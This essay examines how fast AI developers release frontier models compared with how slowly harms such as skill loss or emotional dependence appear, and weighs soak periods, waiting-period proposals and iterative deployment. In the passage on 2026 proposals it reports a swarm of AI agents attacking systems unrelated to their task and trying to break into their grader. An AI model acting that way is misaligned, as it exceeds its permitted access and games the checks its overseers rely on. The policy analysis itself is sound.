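# AI model release cadence and the latency of societal harms

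## How often models are released and what a soak period would have to cover

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each released a new leading general-purpose AI model every two to four months. Some of the effects that worry researchers and governments build up more slowly. An employee who hands a task to a model may take a year to lose the skill, and a school may need several terms to notice that its pupils have learned less. Policymakers therefore have to work out whether anyone can observe a model long enough to find its slow harms before the company replaces it. Some people want a waiting period for each model. Others think frequent small releases serve as the test, or would rather monitor society as a whole than any single model.

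Suppose a harm takes nine months to establish and the developer releases a new model every two months. By the time researchers can show that the first model caused the harm, the developer will have released four newer ones, and many of the first model's users will have switched to one of them.

Release cadence is the time between one developer's successive frontier model releases. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available when it is released. A soak period is a fixed time during which people use a model under observation before the developer widens its use or takes another step. The term comes from engineering, where a soak test runs a system under normal load for days to find faults that a short test misses.

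The nine months in the example have two parts. Onset latency is the time from first exposure to a model until the harm exists in the people or institutions exposed. Detection lag is the further time until somebody has measured the harm and traced it to its cause. The distinction matters because money and effort can shorten only the detection lag. More frequent surveys and better access to usage data do this, but they don't change the onset latency of a harm that takes six months of use to form.

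Detection lag can be long even when harms are measured routinely. If a survey runs once a year, a harm that arises at a random moment will go unmeasured for six months on average, and for up to twelve, before any analysis begins. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They are writing about tracking capabilities, but a yearly survey of harms would have the same problem. Even a fault with zero onset latency can take weeks to fix. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a change on 10 January 2026 accidentally shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spent reasoning on its "Extended" setting, and OpenAI restored the setting 25 days later.

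### Why a limit on immediate errors misses slow harms

Software companies check new versions quickly by giving them to a small share of users, counting crashes, complaints or flagged outputs, and withdrawing a version if the rate passes a limit. AI developers do this too, and it works for faults that show up in these counts. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags.

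That fault was visible in the outputs themselves, but when a harm is slow, every output can look acceptable. Similarly, a program that leaks memory answers each request correctly until the memory runs out, so its error rate stays at zero for days and then jumps. If a harm takes six months to appear, its measured rate during the first month is zero, however large it eventually becomes, and the model stays within any limit the developer sets.

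Adding users does not make up for a short soak period. A million people using a model for one month produce a million user-months of data, but none of them has reached month six. If latency varies from person to person, a large enough group will contain a few early cases, though it is harder to establish whether those cases predict the rest. A limit on immediate errors can only establish that a model has no faults that appear quickly.

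### The cadence in 2025 and 2026

Counting releases takes a rule about what counts. For one of the analyses in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group kept the mainline numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and dropped minor variants. Roughly the same rule gives this list:

| Developer | Releases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (7 Aug 2025), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar 2026), GPT-5.5 (24 Apr), GPT-5.6 (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | 67 days |
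| Anthropic, Opus models | Opus 4 (22 May 2025), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov), Opus 4.6 (5 Feb 2026), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Opus 5 (24 Jul) | 71 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (17 Jun 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May) | 112 days |

OpenAI's *Changelog* gives the company's release dates from March to July 2026. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* covers the first autumn launch, and Riley's (2026) *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra* covers the second. The intervals vary widely around the average, with 98 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 but 28 days between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3 is missing from the list because OpenAI released it in parts, a coding model in February and a quick chat model in March. Counting it as one more release lowers the average to 58 days. Counting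 only whole-number generations gives a much longer interval, since almost 13 months passed between GPT-5 and GPT-6.

Anthropic's release rate is harder to measure because the company has had two lines near the frontier since June 2026. The *Claude Platform release notes* date Opus 5 to 24 July and Claude Fable 5.1, which costs twice as much to use, to 1 September. They describe Fable 5.1 as the successor to Fable 5, which came out 84 days earlier. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page shows that a third Fable model has since followed. Releases within each line are two to three months apart. Across both lines, the company released four models between 28 May and 1 September, about one a month. The separate lines are the better guide for slow harms, because a successor is the developer's next model that takes over an earlier model's main uses, and a cheaper model sold alongside an expensive one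 does not necessarily do that.

Google's figure is the least certain. Google Cloud's *model versions* page confirms the release date of Gemini 3.5 Flash, but whether that model belongs on the list is debatable, because Flash models are Google's smaller, faster ones and this one scored slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro on Epoch's capability index (154.9 against 155.1). Two more Flash models were in use by late August, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, and Releasebot's *Google Release Notes* show that Gemini 4 models were available to programmers by 3 December. Three months between releases is a reasonable working figure for Google, and two months for OpenAI and Anthropic.

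The industry-wide cadence is much faster than any of these. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 within eleven days of each other in November 2025. From then until GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the three companies released at least 16 models of this rank, including Fable, or about one every 20 days. This rate describes the market a customer faces, but it is a poor measure of how long any one model stays in use, since a person who talks to ChatGPT every day does not switch to Gemini just because Google has released a new model.

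Epoch AI has measured how long each model stays the most capable one available. It ranked models on a capability index that combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, then counted the days from when one model took the lead to when the next one did. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The seventeen models that led after it, up to June 2026, held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

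Some changes of leader reflect only small differences in score. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even one well inside the margin of error, and acknowledges that several leads would lengthen somewhat if it counted only statistically significant changes. In the last entries, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, with an uncertainty range of 158 to 170, and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the steps between leaders now come faster but are smaller. The new leader may come from a rival or from the same developer, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, and in either case users of the old model may stay with it for months. The seven weeks therefore measure how quickly the top of the index changes, and are a weaker guide to how much time an observer has.

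### Minor versions and the models most people use

Developers also make smaller changes between numbered releases, and for some slow harms these could matter more than a gain on benchmarks. One possible harm is emotional dependence on a chatbot, and its suspected cause is the chatbot's manner. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. On 10 February it updated the same model to be more measured, on 3 March it introduced GPT-5.3 Instant with another change of tone, and on 16 March it changed how that model ends its answers. A researcher studying ChatGPT users over those 53 days would have had to account for four different manners, only one of which came with a new version number.

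Frontier releases also reach different people at different times. When OpenAI brought GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT in July 2026, it left out free users. In March it had given them GPT-5.4 mini, a small model that most lists of frontier releases would omit. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) describes much of OpenAI's work since September as an effort to deliver flagship-level ability at a fraction of the cost, which resulted in GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. A rule that tracks capability classes these cheaper models as "minor", but if they account for most everyday use, a harm that depends on everyday use will start with them.

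Onset latency is measured from first exposure, which may not be the announcement date. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to members of its cybersecurity programme and some days later to paying users, an order that 9to5Mac compares with the release of GPT-5.6. This is a staged release, in which each step gives access to more users or adds functions. Stages that last days give very little chance of detecting a harm that takes months to appear.

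### How many successors come out before the verdict

With onset latency L, detection lag D and cadence c, all in months, the number of successors released before the verdict on a model is about

(L + D) / c.

For L = 6, D = 3 and c = 2, this comes to 4.5. On an exact two-month schedule, four successors will have been released by month nine, and the fifth is due a month later.

OpenAI released four successors to GPT-5.1 within nine months (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6). Anthropic also released four successors to Opus 4.5 within nine months (Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5). These counts exclude GPT-5.3 and the Fable line.

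A verdict arrives before the first successor only if L + D is smaller than c, which at the present cadence means finding and tracing the harm within about two months of first use. A harm that takes two weeks to appear and two more to trace meets that condition. If L is six months, better measurement can't meet it, because even a D of zero leaves three successors. With L still at six months and D at three, doubling the time between releases to four months leaves 2.25. For a harm with an onset latency of two years and a detection lag of one, 18 successors are released before the verdict at today's cadence.

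The formula assumes that people keep using a model until the harm has formed, but often they cannot. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 118 days after release, and automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. If its ChatGPT users developed a harm with a six-month latency, they did so while using more than one model, and it isn't obvious what a verdict on GPT-5.1 alone would mean.

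Anthropic keeps its models available to programmers for longer. Opus 4.1's service life, the time from release until nobody can use the model, is exactly one year, according to the dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. A nine-month soak would fit within that year, with three months left over.

### Three ways to schedule a soak

A developer who accepted a nine-month soak period, with six months for the harm to form and three to detect it, could schedule releases in at least three ways.

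On a gated schedule, the developer releases the next model only after the verdict on the last one is in. On a pipelined schedule, every model spends the full soak period with a limited group of users, and several models soak at once. On an overlapping schedule, which is close to what the companies do now, the developer releases every model at once and observers study it while its successors are already arriving. With the same numbers as before:

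| Schedule | Time between public releases | Age of a model when the public gets it | Successors already public at the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 9 months | new | 0 |
| Pipelined | 2 months | 9 months | 0 |
| Overlapping | 2 months | new | 4 |

The pipelined row shows that a long soak is compatible with a fast cadence, at least in arithmetic. After a single delay of nine months at the start, the public would again get a new model every two months, though each would be nine months old on release. A longer soak increases the number of models under observation at the same time. That number is the soak period divided by the cadence, which is 4.5 here, so four or five models would be under observation at any moment.

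Gating slows releases the most. Over three years it allows four successors, compared with 18 at the present cadence. Development would presumably continue between releases, so each model would differ more from the one before it, and evidence gathered on the old model would be a poorer guide to the new one. Gating also protects the public less than it may seem to, because everyone uses the first model during its nine months of observation and would be exposed throughout if it were harmful. It does prevent further untested models from being released during that time.

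Pipelining confines the exposure to the test users, but the public gets models that are nine months old on arrival and eleven months old when the next one comes. Going by the median lead on Epoch's index, about five or six models would have taken the top spot in that time, which roughly indicates how far a developer's public models would fall behind the frontier if no other developer did this. The developer would meanwhile have access to models four or five releases ahead of the public's. That widens the internal-external gap, the difference in capability between the models a developer uses itself and those the public can use.

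A shared fault can also hold up several models in the pipeline. Suppose the first model fails at month nine and the four behind it have the same fault, as closely related models might. The earliest corrected model would then enter the soak at month ten and reach the public at month 19, and the developer would be strongly tempted to shorten the soak.

The test groups would also have to be large. If a harm affects one user in 10,000 during the soak period, a group needs about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. It needs many more to distinguish a real increase from the usual rate of problems such as depression or job loss. Four or five such groups would have to run at the same time, and their members would have to stay on one ageing model for nine months while newer ones exist. This looks feasible for companies with very large user bases, but it is much more than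 the few days of limited access that GPT-6 Astra had.

Under an overlapping schedule, users get the newest model every two months and observers may learn as much as they would under the other schedules, but the verdict on a model comes too late to stop the next four releases. It can influence the fifth successor at the earliest, and only if one month is enough to correct the fault. If the successors inherit the fault, the public will have lived with it for ten months by then, only one month longer than under gating. The two schedules differ more on new faults, because an overlapping schedule always has four or five models in public use, or recently replaced, whose verdicts are still to come.

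Overlap probably lengthens the detection lag as well. When people have used five models in nine months, researchers have to work out which of them caused the harm, and they may no longer have the older ones to compare. Anthropic lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retirement. When it retired Opus 4.1 in August 2026, it let researchers apply for continued access. That helps with laboratory comparisons, but researchers still can't observe ordinary use of a model after its users have all moved to something else. So D depends partly on c, and the formula understates the effect of a faster cadence.

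The most serious gap in pipelining is that its soak period misses harms that appear only under mass use. Suppose a model writes excellent job applications. A test group of 30,000 people scattered across a country gains a small advantage, and nothing in the data looks like harm. But if most applicants use the model, employers can no longer learn much from a written application, and they change how they hire, perhaps harming people who never used the model. No limited group will show this, however long the soak, because the cause is the share of people using the model and the harm falls on an institution. Gated and overlapping schedules do expose the model to mass use while observers watch. Under a pipelined schedule, the model passes its soak at month nine and goes to everyone, and only then can observers start to look for this kind of harm. They reach a conclusion at month 18, when four successors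 are already public.

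## The case for making each model wait

A developer can stop a harmful model most easily before many people use it, when doing so means losing some revenue and repairing or retraining the model. A year after release, businesses have built products on the model, employees have lost practice at the tasks they gave it, and schools have rewritten their courses around it. Withdrawing the model then causes disruption and comes too late for the people already affected.

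Limiting the number of users reduces harm even if researchers take just as long to detect it. Suppose a model eventually harms one in 1,000 of its regular users, and researchers need nine months to find this out. If the developer gives the model to only 100,000 people for those nine months, about 100 of them will be harmed, compared with about 500,000 if it releases the model to 500 million people at once.

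Supporters of waiting also argue that a developer who releases a new model before learning the effects of the last one will repeat its mistakes. Developers usually reuse much of their training data and many of their methods from one model to the next. If one of those choices causes a harm that is slow to appear, the developer has no reason to change it until the harm is found. By then, at today's pace, it may have repeated the choice in four more models, while a developer who waited would have made it only once.

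Both arguments assume that somebody learns something during the wait. If nobody uses the model in that time, or nobody measures its effects, the delay postpones the harm but the developer learns nothing.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user typed in. On 14 February it announced the model and published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It held back the training data and the three larger versions, the biggest of which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

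OpenAI used the time to look for misuse. Its staff monitored online forums for signs that people were planning to abuse the model, and it gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions. It described the results in a 2019 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, and said it had found no strong evidence of actual misuse. Researchers at Cornell University asked readers to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, the third version 6.72 and the second 6.07. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

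Supporters of waiting want a developer to have evidence about one step before it takes the next, and the credibility scores are the best example of this from 2019. The full model was only slightly more convincing than the version already public, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing it.

The absence of misuse is harder to interpret. Perhaps the delay gave others time to prepare, or perhaps GPT-2 was never good enough to be worth abusing. OpenAI conceded that it couldn't know of every threat. It also did not fully control the timing, because two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

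GPT-2's staged release was a poor test for slow harms. The versions came out only about three months apart, so each was observed for much less than nine months before the next one. More importantly, GPT-2 was a file for programmers to download, and hardly anyone relied on it for daily work, study or company. Nobody could have found a loss of skill or emotional dependence in its users, however long OpenAI had waited.

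### The proposals of 2026

The waiting periods under discussion in 2026 mostly address a different danger, that AI capabilities could grow faster than anyone can check them. This could happen if each model speeds up work on its successor. AI developers now use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gives two reasons. AI has been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it helps to build the next generation. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei wants developers to use the extra time to align their models (make them pursue what their developers intend) and build safeguards.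 He says society also needs time to deliberate.

At the end of November, Amodei followed this with principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One principle would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, according to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). A government agency could later lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) also quotes that commitment and reports that it covers each model that advances the frontier, starting when training ends.

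The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likes the idea but wants the public to have the model during the wait. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he proposes that no developer may use a model to build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. He argues that building a successor is the most dangerous use of a model, so a developer that doesn't trust its safeguards enough for public release should trust them even less for this internal work. The rule would still let a company delay release while it prepares safeguards, and the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research. Brinton proposed a similar rule a week earlier in *If it's not safe for the public*, but with no minimum period.

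annawang (2026) proposes a more detailed scheme in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model as it stands, and sends an outside auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that matches only that exact copy. For a set number of days afterwards, the developer's staff may use the copy only for safety testing. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90. Training may continue during this period, because a ban on training would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named copy, for instance to repair a model that was already causing damage.

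The hash would also be useful in a soak period for slow harms, because it would identify which model the observers studied. But it would miss some changes, since a developer can alter a chatbot's manner by rewriting its standing instructions without changing the hash.

The longest proposed wait comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested, as one of four options, that companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research.

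| Proposal | What starts the clock | What the developer may not do during the wait | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, for a law | End of training | Use the model to improve future frontier models | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Anthropic's trial | End of training | Use the model to improve future models | 14 days |
| Patel | Public release | Use the model to build its successor | At least 90 days |
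| annawang | Filing of the hash with an auditor | Use the model internally, except for safety testing | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 |
| Lifland and colleagues | End of training | Use the model for AI research | Perhaps 9 months |

Most of these proposals aim to slow AI-driven AI research and to make time for alignment testing. Lifland and colleagues write that they focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Patel's aims are broader and include alerting the public and governments to what the models can do. None of the five rules was designed to find out whether a model erodes skills, harms learning or makes people dependent on it.

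Amodei's rule limits research and leaves releases to the developer. Under the rule, a developer could release a model to everyone on the day training ends and spend the next 60 days doing its research with the previous model. It could also keep the new model from the public for all 60 days.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. The pause directly limits public exposure, but it also leaves researchers with no ordinary users of the new models to study, and the internal-external gap may grow while it lasts.

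### What 14, 60 or 90 days could reveal

Two weeks of wide use is enough to find some faults. People who want to break a model's safeguards start trying within hours, and a rise in harmful outputs appears in the developer's logs within days. An agent that attacks the wrong computer does visible damage at once. By day 60 or 90, a bank might notice a new kind of fraud, and a careful survey might find that some users sleep less or see fewer friends.

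For slower harms, a short wait can find only the people whom the harm affects early. How many there are depends on how the harm develops. Take a harm that needs six months of use on average, and suppose that everyone starts using the model on the same day. If each user runs the same risk every day, a fair number of cases appear early. Many slow harms probably build up, however. An employee first hands over a few tasks, then stops practising them, then forgets the details and finally can't do the work alone. If the harm has to pass through four such stages, each lasting about six and a half weeks on average, very few people reach the end quickly:

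| Time since first use | Share of eventual cases, if the daily risk is constant | Share of eventual cases, if the harm passes through four stages |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | 0.03% |
| 60 days | 28% | 4.5% |
| 90 days | 39% | 14% |

These figures are illustrative and leave out the time researchers need to notice the cases and trace them to the model. Still, the last column suggests that a 14-day wait can do little about a harm that builds up. If such a harm eventually reached one in 1,000 of 500 million users, about 150 cases would exist worldwide on day 14, and nobody would pick them out from the usual number of people struggling at work. By day 90 there would be almost 70,000. A well-designed study might find them if it had started on the first day and had a comparison group.

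Some evidence of harm also comes from scheduled events, which a longer wait can't bring forward. A model released in October will have been in use for 90 days by January, before many schools hold the exams that would show a drop in learning. Employers often review their hiring once a year.

Of the five rules, only Patel's guarantees that the public will use the model during the wait. Safety testers can question a model and watch it work, but they can't tell from this how using it for a term would affect a pupil.

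The waiting periods may be too short even for alignment, the purpose most of these rules serve. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that are harder to bring out quickly, such as those that appear only during long tasks, when many copies work together or when a model keeps memories. Public use would not necessarily reveal them either. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds Patel's proposal very convincing overall but doubts that a trouble-free public period is much evidence that a model is safe to use for AI research. This doubt seems reasonable because ordinary users rarely give a model the opportunities it would have while training its successor.

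A 90-day rule might indirectly help people watching for slow harms if it slowed releases. Under Patel's rule, a developer that wanted each model to help build the next would need at least 90 days plus building time between releases. OpenAI's releases are now 67 days apart on average. The gap might not grow, however, because the developer could keep to its old schedule by doing the research with an older model.

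### How much delay a wait would cause

Several authors have estimated how long these waiting periods would delay very capable AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier points: when AI can do all AI research as well as the best humans, and when it can do nearly all white-collar work.

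| Length of wait | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | All AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | 126 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model. It is less than the sum of the waits because research continues during each one. As Gould and Bostock explain, the developer keeps working with the best model it is already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

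Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. A rule that covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities", in Amodei's wording, might cause less delay. The 14-day figures assume that the developer keeps up the practice throughout the period when AI research accelerates. Lifland's numbers are medians of wide distributions. The agreement between the two sets of estimates is also weaker support than it looks, because Gould and Bostock used a model of AI progress built by Lifland's own group, the AI Futures Project. If that model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, both sets are wrong in the same direction.

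Häggström reaches a similar verdict on the 14-day trial with simpler arithmetic. If Anthropic builds six more generations of models before it can no longer control them, and all progress stops during each wait, the trial gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström considers both assumptions favourable to Anthropic and still finds 84 days hopelessly short for a company that believes its product might be catastrophic. Gould and Bostock get only 37 days, largely because they let research continue during the wait. Häggström wants the company to stop building such models, whatever its rivals do.

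In September, Amodei had written that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that the present proposals would gain less time than that. Lifland considers them a good first step but recommends a longer wait. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power companies use to make models more capable would gain about a year if it began in January 2027. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate such caps as equal to or slightly better than waiting periods, and would ideally combine the two.

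Any of these rules also needs enforcement. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could break a ban on internal use by running the forbidden research on chips that nobody monitors. To confirm a 60-day wait, an auditor therefore has to know what all the company's computers are doing. By contrast, anyone can check whether a company has held back a public release.

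The estimated delays would help only modestly with slow societal harms. Delaying superintelligence by four months would give researchers that much longer to study the effects of weaker models, but that isn't enough for a harm that takes nine months to establish. The delay also wouldn't give people more time with any one model, which a soak period requires.

### An economic argument for gradual adoption

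*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), offers the most careful theoretical support for waiting. It examines how fast a society should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be harmful, and shows which conditions make waiting worthwhile. It doesn't give a length for a soak period, because it deals with one technology spreading through the economy over decades.

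In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some probability that the new technology will lead to a "disaster", the point at which its harmful uses become apparent. They have in mind effects such as mass unemployment or disinformation that damages democracy. If the disaster comes, every sector using the new technology is damaged, and some of those sectors can't switch back. They cite secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

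While no disaster occurs, society becomes more confident that none will. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare should switch a sector to the new technology when

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − G)].

Here N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, in the simple case where the new one suits every sector equally well. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is the harmful kind, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if it is harmful, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The term in square brackets is the loss from being stuck forever, which is the lost output of the old technology plus the damage δ beyond what the new one produces. The old technology grows at rate g and the new one at rate G, while ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future.

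The formula shows why adoption should be gradual. At first, μ is high and N is barely larger than O, so switching gains little and risks a lot. As years pass without incident, μ falls and N grows relative to O. Sectors meet the condition for switching in order of potential damage, from lowest to highest.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance of disaster, an average of 20 years until it arrives, and a 50% chance of getting stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. Under the formula, the first sectors switch only in about year 18. A sector where the damage would be twice its output switches in about year 29, and one where it would be four times its output in about year 40.

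A faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years, although the first sectors can switch in about year 9. Faster growth makes the technology more useful, but it also makes the damage grow faster, and that damage is permanent in sectors that are stuck with the technology. A short delay sacrifices little compared with the large benefits still to come. For AI, this contradicts the common argument that rapid progress is a reason to adopt quickly.

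In this model, private companies would adopt a new technology too early because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. The paper's example is disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms. One remedy in the paper is a rule that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and makes high-risk sectors wait until a set date. This suggests that a government could set soak periods by sector rather than for every use at once, letting offices use a new AI model immediately and keeping it out of schools until the results are in.

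The strength of the case for waiting depends on the argument's assumptions. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, making the right side zero too, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it produces more than the old one. Much of the case therefore rests on irreversibility, which probably varies between harms. A company can cancel a subscription in a day, whereas a pupil who missed two years of writing practice may never fully catch up. The result about faster growth holds only if the damages exceed the benefits. If they are smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption, although the planner should still proceed gradually. The authors also assume that nobody can prevent the misuse itself, and they acknowledge that faster adoption may be best if regulation can do so. They stress that their parameter values are very uncertain.

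The pace of learning matters just as much. With the numbers in the example, 90 days without visible harm lower the estimated chance of a disaster from 20% to 19.8%, and nine months lower it to 19.4%. If harms take 20 years on average to appear, a regulator would learn little from any waiting period under discussion. But if a harm usually appears within months, nine months without it would be real evidence.

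The assumption that matters most for AI models is that society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That seems plausible for misuse. Researchers learned how convincing GPT-2's fake news was, for example, while the full model was still private. It is much less plausible for harms that form through months of ordinary use, or that appear only once most people have the model, because having fewer users then means having less evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman recognise that early adoption might help society learn and might justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. Gans (2024) examines the same choice about how fast to adopt AI, and Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* argues for small-scale experiments instead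 of a pause.

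## The case for frequent small releases

If a harm appears only after people have used a model for months, delaying the model's release also delays evidence of the harm. Supporters of iterative deployment therefore favor releasing models often, in small steps, and learning from how people use them. They argue that real use reveals problems no laboratory would have found, and that society adapts more easily to a series of small changes than to one large one. A company that releases often can also correct a fault in its next version.

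### OpenAI's reasons, from 2022 to 2026

The evidence for the first argument comes mostly from GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside programmers in June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) covers the first 21 months. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but many of the hundreds of people it stopped were trying to misuse the model in ways it had not foreseen or had expected to be rare, such as advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's texts, because past propagandists had written long articles. A pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking, and the staff came to suspect that short posts were the greater risk.

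All of these discoveries concern misuse, which a company can see in the texts its model writes. OpenAI had much less to report on slower effects, even after almost two years of real use. It suspected that GPT-3 was already affecting the labour market, and knew of individual cases where the model had displaced or created work, but admitted that "we lack a good understanding of the net effects". Its internal studies of social impact had often left it with more questions than answers.

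The argument about adaptation became prominent in 2023. In February, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand AI, adjust the economy and write regulations while the stakes are still low. It also said that the company would "significantly change" its plans if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. In April, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* added that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Even with iterative deployment, OpenAI had kept GPT-4 back for more than six months after training to make it safer, and it expected that later models might need longer.

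By March 2025 OpenAI had turned the policy into a general theory, which it set out in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company said it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, experience with weak systems would teach little, and the best preparation would be to treat every system as more dangerous than it looked. It now expected systems to improve continuously, so that it could make each one safe by learning from the one before. It gave its staged release of GPT-2 as an example of the older, more cautious thinking.

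Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI and co-wrote the 2022 document, disputed this. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports his view that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. He also objected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025), that the new statement shifted the burden of proof, so that OpenAI would release a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. For slow harms, this second objection matters more than the first, because nobody can have such evidence about a harm that takes a year to form.

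OpenAI still holds to the policy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "one of our best decisions ever" in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) and described it as the industry standard. In *Our principles* (2026), he repeats that society has to understand and absorb each level of AI capability in turn, and that this "requires time". He also expects periods in which companies and governments will have to solve serious safety or societal problems before going further.

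In practice, OpenAI has become more cautious during 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a form of iterative deployment that begins with limited, monitored use by the company's own staff. In June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). Altman later said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Fortune, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*). In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later. The release steps are still frequent, but the first ones now often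 happen out of public view.

### What the public misses when a company holds a model back

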